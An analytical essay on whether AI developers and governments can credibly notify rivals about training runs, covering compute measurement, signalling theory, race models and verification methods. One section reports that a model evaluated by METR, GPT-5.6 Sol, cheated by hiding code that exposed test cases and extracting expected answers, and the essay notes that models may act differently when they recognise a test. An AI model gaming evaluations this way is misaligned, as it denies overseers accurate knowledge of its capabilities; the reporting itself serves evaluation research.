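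A rival that tracked OpenAI's spending would have reached a different conclusion from one that tracked its final training runs. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's projections, that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Total effort was growing while the final training run was shrinking. This example covers only one company at one moment, OpenAI has not confirmed the figures, and Epoch AI itself expected GPT-6 to use more training computation than GPT-4.5. But an intelligence service assessing GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 would have had to make its judgment before it could see whether training computation rose again.

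The amount of computation used to train a model is hard to define. Epoch AI gives the example of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. Honest analysts could disagree about whether the smaller model's total should include the computation used to train the larger one, and a government could exclude it to make its programme look modest.

Algorithms also improve over time, so developers can build a more capable model with the same amount of computation. Researchers at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) put the halving time for language models at about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen.

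The difference between the two ends of that interval becomes large over three years. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every fourteen months, the same amount of computation does 6 times as much work at the end of that period as at the start. If it halves every five months, the same amount does nearly 150 times as much. An analyst who knew the exact size of a rival's training run would therefore still be uncertain by a factor of about 25 when comparing it with a model from three years earlier. The calculation also assumes that the rival improves at the average pace, which doesn't hold for the rival that matters most, one that has just found a better method.

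A government can still learn something about an AI programme from its supply of chips. A small supply is fairly good evidence of a small programme, because a laboratory with a few hundred chips will not train a leading model from scratch. But a large supply is much weaker evidence that a programme is alarming.

### Developers are unsure too

A spy inside an AI laboratory would find out more than a satellite, but might still not learn how capable a model is, because the people who built it may not know. In the Soviet case, senior officers knew that Khrushchev was bluffing, so Penkovskiy could report it.

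METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, encountered this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each would take a skilled person. It then uses these times to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests METR was going to use, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. According to R&D World, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before. The result then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

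| Treatment of the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a figure of 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which rival developer Anthropic had released some months before. A figure of 270 hours would mean it could complete a single task that takes a person nearly seven working weeks, which might reasonably alarm a foreign government. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

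It isn't obvious which figure a foreign government should use. A model that finds the answer instead of working it out has shown some ability to get around barriers people put in its way, but not that it can do a month of programming. An intelligence service might care more about the first ability. Even METR, which had access no rival would have, including to the model's written reasoning, couldn't settle the question.

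The harness, the software that passes a model each test task and returns its answers, can matter as much as the scoring. A model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles with a plain harness and 95% with one that helps it keep notes as it works. The lower score would be fairer for comparing models if every company's model used the plain harness, but the higher score would probably be a better guide to what the developer could do with the model.

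Elicitation includes finding the right harness and deciding how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model breaks into a mock network in one attempt out of ten. If it gets twenty independent attempts, its chance of getting in at least once is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Two testers could therefore correctly report success rates of 10% and 88% for the same model if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed twenty.

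Testers can't know that they have tried everything, so a low score may mean only that they stopped too early. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Cheating can raise the score, as it could with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Missile owners face some uncertainty too. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviet leaders could not have had much confidence in their newest missiles until they had tested them properly. But they knew how many they had. An AI laboratory may know how many chips it has and still be unsure whether its model can do a day's work or seven weeks' worth.

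### Telling military from civilian use

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe theorize that how hard it is to bring a technology under arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. A rival has to inspect more closely to catch cheating when the uses look alike, and inspectors will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used.

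Long-range rockets show how much it can matter whether rivals can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, ICBMs sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit their missiles. Vaynman and Volpe stress that this change in the rockets was separate from the improvement in reconnaissance satellites.

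Civilian and military nuclear plants can look identical, but they have few other uses and are separate from other industries, so states can admit inspectors without exposing their armies or most of their economies. Inspectors in a shipyard would see many other secrets, but a battleship's guns and armour are easy to recognise, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not use inspectors.

Arms control is hardest when a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses look alike. Satellites moved into this group in the 1970s, when a craft that could repair a satellite could also destroy one, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Among the technologies Vaynman and Volpe examined, the only agreement in this group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall into this group too, and suggest that states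 would do better to regulate how they behave than what they possess.

The study's prediction about AI is an extrapolation, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies it covered, and only five of those fell into the worst group. Political relations also changed during the years of the failed space talks. Still, the two problems the study identifies are easy to recognise in a large training run. Civilian and military runs use the same chips, and anyone close enough to tell them apart would probably learn how the company trains its models.

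A voluntary notice doesn't limit weapons, but the receiver would still want to check a claim that a run was commercial. The sender might help, but otherwise the receiver has only the kinds of evidence in the table below.

| | What can outsiders count? | How fast can it change? | Does its purpose show? | Does the owner know its strength? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Launchers, silos, submarines | Over months or years | Usually, once missiles and space rockets look different | It knows the number, and the performance after testing |
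| Troop exercises | Soldiers, tanks, aircraft | Over days or weeks | Partly, since an exercise can hide preparations for an attack | It knows the size, but less about how well the troops would fight |
| Biological research | Laboratories, equipment, published papers | Over weeks or months | Often not, since vaccine and weapons work can overlap | Only partly, because experiments can surprise |
| AI | Data centres, chips, power, released models | Over months for new models, and within days for new software around an old one | Rarely | Only partly, because results depend on elicitation and scoring |

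Biological research is the closest match to AI, since its equipment is also ordinary and its results can also surprise researchers. AI is easier to see in one respect, because nobody can run a hundred thousand chips in a basement. But a developer can copy a finished model onto thousands of machines in a day, so large-scale use may follow the first success very quickly.

### Could AI be easier to see than weapons?

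There is a good case that AI capability is easier to observe than this suggests. Companies sell access to new models by subscription, whereas American analysts in 1960 could not buy the newest Soviet missile. AI companies also publicise new models in detail because they compete for customers, investors and staff. Leading Chinese companies often release models that anyone can download and examine. A rival with a strong AI programme can also interpret what it sees far better than an outsider, because it knows from experience what a given number of chips can produce.

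Spying also seems easier. Delaney expects American laboratories' security to be too weak to stop China from following their technical progress. There have been many leaks. *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes how a hacker, apparently without any government's help, got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about the design of its models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

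Epoch AI found that abilities which first appear in the best models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, partly because models small enough to run on a personal computer catch up so quickly. A rival can then study a model similar to last year's leading one on its own machines instead of relying on rumours.

This evidence is strong for models released some time ago and weaker for the model a laboratory is training now. By mid-2025, METR had found that the length of tasks AI systems could handle was doubling about every seven months, and it has measured a faster pace since. Even at the slower rate, a rival nine months behind has a model that can handle tasks only about 40% as long as the leader's. A nine-month lag mattered less with missiles, because a launch site took longer than that to build. The gap may also look smaller to the rival than it is, because the rival can compare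 its models only with those the leader has released or failed to protect.

Espionage could reveal more about a rival's AI capability, but AI Frontiers argues that a state may be unable to tell whether a foreign spy wants to monitor its progress or steal its model, so spying meant to ease one state's suspicions can raise the other's. Spies may also be misled. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength, whereas AI Frontiers expects a government to spread false information that makes its AI programme look less advanced, to avoid the sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction threatens.

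The two sides also wouldn't see each other equally well. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese intelligence has the easier task, because American security is lax and China's closed political system makes its laboratories harder to infiltrate. American analysts, however, have more open Chinese models to examine. Each government could easily overestimate how much the other has found out. For example, an American laboratory that assumes Chinese spies have read its plans may see no point in announcing that its next run is for a commercial product, even if the spies have seen only the building and its power supply.

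## When would a notice calm a rival, and when would it alarm one?

Suppose the American laboratory announces that its next training run is for a commercial product. Chinese officials must decide whether to believe it, knowing that a laboratory working on a weapon might well have announced the same thing. Even if they believe the notice, it could make matters worse, because true news can be frightening. Economists and political scientists have studied both problems for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

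### Why a free message may carry no information

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it involves no expense or penalty, whether the message is true or false. The classic analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver knows what the sender wants, interprets the message in that light, and then takes an action that affects them both.

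The sender can convey more when it and its rival want similar things. In an example adapted from *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024), the threat from a country's AI programme could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The rival wants its response to match the threat, while the country wants a response 10 points milder. The country cannot credibly report the exact figure, because if the rival believed such reports, a country at 70 would claim to be at 60.

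The country can still credibly say whether the figure is above or below 70. If it says "below", the rival responds at 35, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the rival responds at 85. A country at exactly 70 wants a response of 60, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference. Any other country gets a response closer to the one it wants by telling the truth. But if the country wanted a response at least 25 points milder than the rival did, even this rough message would not be credible, and the rival would do best to ignore it.

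Wolitzky points out that a sender can't convey any information if it wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the truth is. A government that sends a reassuring notice is in nearly that position. It wants the rival to stay calm whether its project is harmless or a bid for dominance, and probably wants this more in the second case. It would send the notice either way, so the rival learns nothing by receiving it.

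A message that would be easy to fake is more believable when the two sides' interests coincide. If an AI agent is spreading through networks in both countries, both governments want to stop it, and neither has much reason to doubt the other's warning. Reputation may help too. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites work by the political scientist Anne Sartori on how a state's need to keep its bargaining reputation makes its threats more credible. Similarly, a country that had sent twenty accurate notices would risk its reputation by sending a false one. But reputation protects least against a real bid for dominance, because a state that expects to win permanently will not need its reputation afterwards.

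### Costs that fall on a deceiver

If words alone are not enough, a sender can also risk punishment or spend money to be believed. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes both methods. Leaders can tie their hands, by making a public commitment that voters or colleagues will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

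A reassuring signal is not credible just because sending it requires a large sacrifice. Suppose that calming the rival is worth 4 to a country with a harmless project and 10 to a country making a bid, which has more to lose from sabotage. If either country would lose 5 by sending a signal, only the deceptive country making the bid would send it. If the honest country would lose 2 and the deceptive one 12, only the honest country would send it. Letting outsiders monitor a data centre could work like this. A company that uses the building to serve customers would lose some privacy, while a secret weapons project would have to move out.

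The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It used four mechanisms from the scholarly literature, including Fearon's two:

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
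| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration of algorithms, large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Bit by bit in the future | Sustained verification, accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover some later | More interpretable models, work on technical standards |

Instalment costs look the most promising for notification, because a deceiver has to keep its project hidden from every new check. Sunk costs look weaker, because a government seeking dominance would want good testing facilities anyway, and they cost little compared with a very large training run. Whether tying hands works depends on the audience. Voters might punish a president for breaking a promise about AI testing, but they might also approve if he broke it to beat a rival.

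CSET warns that officials can misinterpret signals when they lack the background to assess them, and that companies may see the costs of signals differently from governments. Signals sent at the same time can also support or contradict each other. A laboratory's assurance that its training run is commercial would do little to reassure a rival if its president promised to win the AI race that same week.

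States seem to find it harder to reassure a rival than to threaten one. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a state can often show it is willing to fight by doing something that would hurt only a less determined state. Gestures of reassurance usually harm honest states too, often by leaving them more vulnerable. Announcing the size of a training run helps a laboratory's competitors, so even an honest laboratory that doesn't seek dominance may keep quiet. A laboratory that is hiding its pursuit of dominance can then keep quiet without standing out.

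Yoder adds that a rising state has reason to cooperate while it is still weak. Its good conduct may show only that it is not yet strong enough to behave otherwise. If AI is about to make a country much stronger, its candid notices now are poor evidence of what it will do with that strength. Even if the country gives notice of all its commercial training runs, the rival may still wonder about the military ones.

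### What silence gives away

So far the sender has been free to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a line of research that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot falsify it. A seller, for example, might show a buyer a genuine test certificate or withhold it.

Under that assumption, silence can be revealing. Suppose projects have danger grades of 0, 1, 2 or 3, all equally common, and each country can choose to prove its project's grade. If nobody speaks, the rival assumes the average, 1.5, so countries with grades 0 and 1 gain by coming forward. The rival then knows that the silent ones have grade 2 or 3 and assumes 2.5, so countries with grade 2 come forward as well. Only countries with grade 3 are left, so the rival can infer their grade from their silence. Economists call this unravelling. If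 it worked for AI, rivals would hardly need an agreement, since every country with a harmless project would have a reason to prove it harmless.

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop if the receiver does not know whether the sender has anything to report. Suppose that 40 out of 100 countries cannot yet prove their grade, perhaps because they have not finished testing, and that their average grade is 1.5. Another 30 can prove that their grade is 2 or 3, with an average of 2.5. If all 70 stay silent, their average grade is (40 × 1.5 + 30 × 2.5) / 70, or about 1.9. A country that can prove grade 2 then looks slightly better by staying silent, so it has no reason to disclose its grade, and silence no longer shows that a country is grade 3.

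AI progress that outsiders cannot observe, such as a better training method, fits Dye's exception well, because a rival that hears nothing cannot tell whether there was anything to report. Suppose that of 100 foreign laboratories, 95 have made no leap, four have made one and mean no harm, and one has made a leap and plans to use it for dominance. If only the four report, the rival faces 96 silent laboratories, one of which is dangerous. It would put the chance that any given silent laboratory is dangerous at about 1%, as it would have before the reports, so the dangerous laboratory loses almost nothing by staying silent.

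Testing difficulties make a laboratory's silence easier to excuse. After results like those for GPT-5.6 Sol, a laboratory could truthfully say that it does not yet know what its model can do. Or it may know but be unable to prove it without exposing the model.

Silence about a visible build-up is more suspicious than silence about a hidden discovery, because the rival has seen the chips arrive and knows there is something to explain. Notification should therefore work better for easing suspicion about visible activity than for revealing hidden discoveries.

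### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is making a bid for dominance. It then sees a build-up of chips and power that is 90% likely if there is a bid and 30% likely if there is not. The chance of a build-up with a bid is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the chance of a build-up without one is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. The government's estimate therefore rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25%, above the 20% threshold for preventive action in the earlier example.

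A hypothetical example with 400 countries helps show what a notice would change. Their build-ups look identical, but 100 of the countries are making a bid and 300 are harmless. The numbers are again invented.

| | Harmless projects that notify | Bids that notify | Belief in a bid after a notice | Belief in a bid after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 285 of 300 | 95 of 100 | 25% | 25% |
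| Checks, and 95% of harmless projects take part | 285 of 300 | 30 of 100 | 9.5% | 82% |
| Checks, and 40% of harmless projects take part | 120 of 300 | 30 of 100 | 20% | 28% |

Without checks, notices are what game theorists call cheap talk. Honest and dishonest senders notify equally often, so the rival's belief stays at 25% whether or not a notice arrives.

If checks let only 30 of the 100 bids pass as harmless, 315 countries can send an acceptable notice, and 30 of them (9.5%) are deceivers. The rival had a reason to attack all 400 countries before, but now it has no reason to attack these 315. The other 85 sent nothing, and 15 of them are harmless countries that may have had secrets to protect or a slow ministry. The rival is now 82% sure that each of the 85 is making a bid, so a good system of notices makes silence more dangerous for honest countries that stay outside it.

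If the checks stay the same but only 40% of harmless projects participate, a notice lowers the belief only to 20%, which is the threshold. The 180 harmless countries that stay silent are slightly worse off than they would be without the system.

In this example, a notice lowers the belief below 20% only if the share of bids that pass the check is less than three quarters of the share of harmless projects that notify. Higher participation can therefore partly make up for a laxer check, and a stricter check for lower participation. A strict check that passes 20% of bids, but that only 25% of harmless projects accept, leaves the belief at 21%, while a lax check that passes 60% of bids, but that 90% of harmless projects accept, lowers it to 18%. Although 18% is still uncomfortably close to the threshold, the comparison suggests that designers should worry at least as much about driving honest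 senders away as about letting a few deceivers in.

Notices cannot calm a government that was very suspicious to begin with. If its initial belief had been 30% instead of 10%, the build-up would have raised it to 56%, and a notice under the best conditions in the table would have lowered it only to 29%.

### When the truth is alarming

In the worked example, the honest message is good news. But an honest message can also show a rival that it is behind, or that the race is close. Several formal models address whether competitors behave more safely when they know each other's position.

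The best-known model of a race to build the first powerful AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by choosing a lower safety level when μ is small.

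Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows anyone's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
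| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own, but few real laboratories know nothing about their own capability. Rivals can, however, influence whether they know each other's. If each team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. Making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private only when enmity is low and cutting corners is an effective way to win, as in the last row.

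*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this design for two states but adds luck, so the state with the lower score sometimes wins. A number called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.1 has a 52% chance if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50.

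States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close race harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high, meaning that the outcome depends more on capabilities and less on luck. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6. The case for telling rivals where one stands therefore depends, like the case for preventive attack, on whether a small lead in AI would settle the contest. Someone who agrees with Mazarr that progress will be gradual should welcome such notices, while someone who expects a lead of a few weeks to decide everything should fear them if the race is close.

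The historical illustrations are less convincing than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the launch of Sputnik as an example of public news in a close race. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up after Sputnik, and the first American satellite followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race as an example of a wide gap that the laggard could not see clearly. The United States believed it was behind, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They suggest that Washington might not have built so fast if the Soviet leaders had backed up their boasts with proof, but its reaction to Sputnik makes that hard to believe.

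Both models apply only partly to notification, because in them the danger is an accident with the technology and neither side can sabotage or bomb the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a large, known gap calms the race, in the sense that the laggard has little hope of winning and so stops cutting corners on safety. A laggard that could attack might do that instead, because proof of a large lead would make it think its rival was more likely to be about to become dominant. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe earlier work by Stafford and colleagues, in which a larger gap lowers the risk between mild competitors but raises it between bitter ones.

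*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that competitors developed AI less safely when they were behind. If governments behave the same way, a leader that truthfully announces its lead may make its rival more reckless.

Some true news would help even fierce competitors. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that advance a dangerous technology. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot reliably observe whether others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that the others will quit first. A notice that a laboratory had paused could prevent this, but only if the others could check it. News of a rival's weakness can also help. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb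 if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### Showing strength on purpose

A receiver must also consider that the sender may want to alarm it. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, 2024), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a formal model to identify three situations in which it makes sense for a state to reveal a secret military capability in a crisis. A much stronger state whose rival has underestimated it can reveal the capability instead of making a more direct show of force. A state facing an equally strong but reckless rival can reveal it to make the rival reconsider the odds. And a state whose forces have performed badly in some other war can do so to restore its reputation.

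In all three situations, the state wants to appear stronger than before so that its rival backs down. A notifying state, by contrast, usually wants to persuade its rival that the development is less threatening than it looks. But the two messages could contain identical facts. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had broken into most of a set of test networks, it might mean this as a courtesy, but Beijing might take it as a threat, especially during a dispute over Taiwan. Jensen and colleagues recommend combining a revelation with diplomacy and other signals so that the rival draws the intended conclusion. The same advice would apply to a reassuring notice, and it suggests sending one in quiet times, when the rival is less likely to mistake it for a threat.

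States and companies also reveal things to mislead or discourage competitors. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can release partial information about a weapon so that its competitors waste money defending against something they only half understand. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reports that economists have suggested firms disclose research progress to signal strength or to scare cautious competitors out of the race. An intelligence service that received a startling test result would have to consider whether it was the target of a similar trick.

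Fear of giving away an advantage discourages states from notifying rivals. Jensen and colleagues warn that a rival may copy a capability or develop a countermeasure. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, found that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if the rival would struggle to counter it. War on the Rocks quotes Robert Work's summary of American policy when he was US deputy defence secretary: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

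By this logic, a model that finds holes in software is a poor candidate for disclosure, since the rival can repair each hole it learns about. A state could disclose the model's general ability and keep the list of holes secret. That would protect the advantage, but it would also give the rival the most frightening part of the news and nothing it could use to defend itself.

### The Chinese response to Claude Mythos Preview

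The best real-world evidence comes from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software and perhaps exploit them. Anthropic said most of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, and it gave access only to a small group of partners and security researchers. Beijing received true and alarming news about a rival's model that it could not examine, though through a public, commercial announcement rather than a notification.

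Public signs of Chinese alarm were weak. At a foreign ministry briefing on 7 May, a reporter asked about possible AI talks with the United States, and the Chinese side replied only that it had no information yet, according to Geopolitechs' May 2026 analysis, *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. The analysis found that Chinese officials and companies were still mainly concerned with existing problems such as American chip restrictions and rules on content. Singapore reacted more visibly, asking operators of its critical infrastructure to reassess their defences. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

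Some commentators expected a much harsher reaction. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written in April, the month before the two presidents met, asserts that China was undoubtedly directing all its intelligence services at Mythos, and that the further behind China thought it was, the more reason it would have for sabotage. The claim about sabotage matches the theory of preventive action, but the essay offers no evidence that China was planning sabotage or that the announcement had changed its plans.

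Imitation is harder to judge because Chinese companies were already trying to catch up. Geopolitechs collects several estimates of how far behind they were. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the gap at six to twelve months, and the US government's AI testing centre found that DeepSeek's V4 trailed the leading American models by about eight months. These figures measure the gap between the two countries, not how China responded to Mythos. Evidence of imitation would have to show that, after the announcement, Chinese laboratories moved money, chips or staff towards finding software flaws faster than they had planned. They might have done so without saying so publicly.

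The clearest change was renewed interest in talks, though much of the visible movement came from Washington. On 24 April a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when the US and Chinese presidents met. According to Geopolitechs, AI safety was back on the two countries' public agenda for the first time since their only official AI dialogue, in May 2024, and Mythos may have been a very important reason. Singer cited the new models as a reason to put AI on the agenda, but he thought talks could go better than in 2024 because China had begun to invest more in AI safety and extreme risks were no longer a concern only for the Americans. One Shanghai laboratory, for instance, had developed its own tests for such risks.

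Chinese observers were wary even of talks. Many doubted that the United States was proposing cooperation for the sake of mutual safety, since it was restricting China's access to chips, and some suspected that joint testing would become a way to gather intelligence. This fits Yoder's account of why reassurance is difficult. An American government that feared a shared danger could send the same message as one that wanted to slow China down.

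The September agreement on an incident channel is weak evidence that alarming news led to diplomacy, because the two presidents had planned to meet before Mythos appeared and the war with Iran had only postponed the meeting. Nobody can observe what Beijing would have done if Anthropic had kept the model secret, or if Washington had told Beijing about it privately beforehand. The public record also probably makes the reaction look calmer than it was. Governments announce talks, but if Beijing responded to Mythos by ordering a theft or starting a secret programme of its own, it would have had strong reasons to hide that.

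## How could a notice be checked without exposing the model?

The Chinese observers' suspicion that joint testing would become a way to gather intelligence also applies to checking notices. Anyone who looks at an AI project closely enough to confirm a notice about it will probably learn other things too, including some that would help them copy or attack the project.

### The inspection dilemma

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons even when both would save money. In their formal model, one state might arm in secret and a second state can monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to give the second state a good chance of catching the first, but not so much that the second would gain more by using what it learned to attack than by keeping the agreement. If the monitoring needed to reassure the second state would reveal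 more than the first can safely allow, they cannot agree.

Suppose a rival wants a 60% chance of catching a false notice. Reading a data centre's power meters might give it a 40% chance and reveal almost nothing else. Reading the training code might give it a 90% chance but also let it learn how to build the model, so the laboratory won't share the code. Most research on verifying claims about AI looks for checks that are more reliable than the meters but reveal less than the code.

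A state that refuses inspection can seem guilty even if it is innocent. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and that this contributed to the 2003 war. A laboratory that keeps inspectors out to protect its trade secrets could arouse the same suspicion.

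The most valuable secret inspectors could find in an AI laboratory is the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas inspecting a missile doesn't give the inspector a missile. Training methods are even easier to take, because an inspector can remember an idea that halves the cost of a training run.

The locations of data centres matter for a different reason, since a government considering sabotage or an attack could use them as a list of targets. Naming the largest sites reveals little because satellites can already find them, but naming a small or hardened site reveals much more.

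Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous for a state with a free press and privately owned sites than for a closed state whose army runs the sites. By that reasoning, the United States could open its data centres more safely than China could. But American laboratories are ahead, so they would lose more if an inspector learned their methods. Each government could therefore believe that the same inspection rules favoured the other.

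In the model, monitoring sometimes misses a secret build-up but never wrongly detects one. That assumption does not suit notification, because notices about AI are meant to prevent false accusations. A check that often misidentified ordinary data centres as secret training sites could do more harm than no check.

### "This run used no more than X"

Suppose a laboratory tells a rival that a training run used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors can't observe FLOP directly, but they can estimate it by counting chips and days. A site with 100,000 chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP under the assumptions used earlier to estimate a run from power draw (10^15 operations a second per chip, 40% useful work and 90 days).

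A suspicious rival would not accept the assumption that the chips ran at 40% of full speed. At full speed they could perform almost 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and many chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, which raises the maximum to about 1.6 × 10^27. Counting chips would therefore be enough to confirm a notice of "less than 2 × 10^27", but a laboratory would have to reveal much more to prove "no more than 10^26".

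Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting, which can lower the ceiling on how much compute a laboratory could have used for training. The laboratory keeps a record of what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a large hidden run. In the example, the site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 69 million of them. If the laboratory can prove its record of that run and of another 130 million chip-hours spent serving customers, about 17 million remain. Even in the chips' fastest mode, these could add only about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the true total is at most 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

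A verifier could test the records by rerunning the work in a few of them, chosen at random, and comparing the results. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared this to a tax audit, which deters fraud without examining every receipt. To disguise a second run of 10^26 FLOP as customer service at the same utilisation, the laboratory would have to falsify about a third of its records. If rerunning the work always exposes a false record, ten random checks would catch the laboratory 98% of the time. The checks could miss small experiments, but the rival is not worried about those.

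Anyone who reruns the work to check a notice needs the code, the data and often the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but admit this would be hard to arrange.

Compute accounting also comes too late to check a notice sent before the training run, when inspectors can only confirm how many chips are present. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, discusses an arrangement that would work before the run. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company renting out the chips would verify the notice before giving access to them. This needs no new hardware. But a developer that owns its data centres would have no cloud company to check it, and the rival might not trust a cloud company from the developer's own country.

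The ceiling also doesn't cover chips located elsewhere. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model by using cloud services to access advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If so, inspectors could have counted every chip in China and still missed the training run.

### "These computers are not training a large model"

A laboratory might instead want to show that a new data centre only answers customers' questions. In pre-training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use tends to be high and to peak together. Power use is often lower and steadier when the chips serve customers. IFP says early evidence suggests that the two are easy to tell apart if nobody tries to hide the difference. But a rival really only needs to catch operators who disguise one as the other, and it is an open question whether power meters would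 still work against them.

Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to restrict the connections between chips. Inspectors might divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still answer customers, because text takes up little space. But chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to its weights. One full update to a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes. Sending it at one megabyte a second would take 23 days, and ordinary training needs many thousands of updates.

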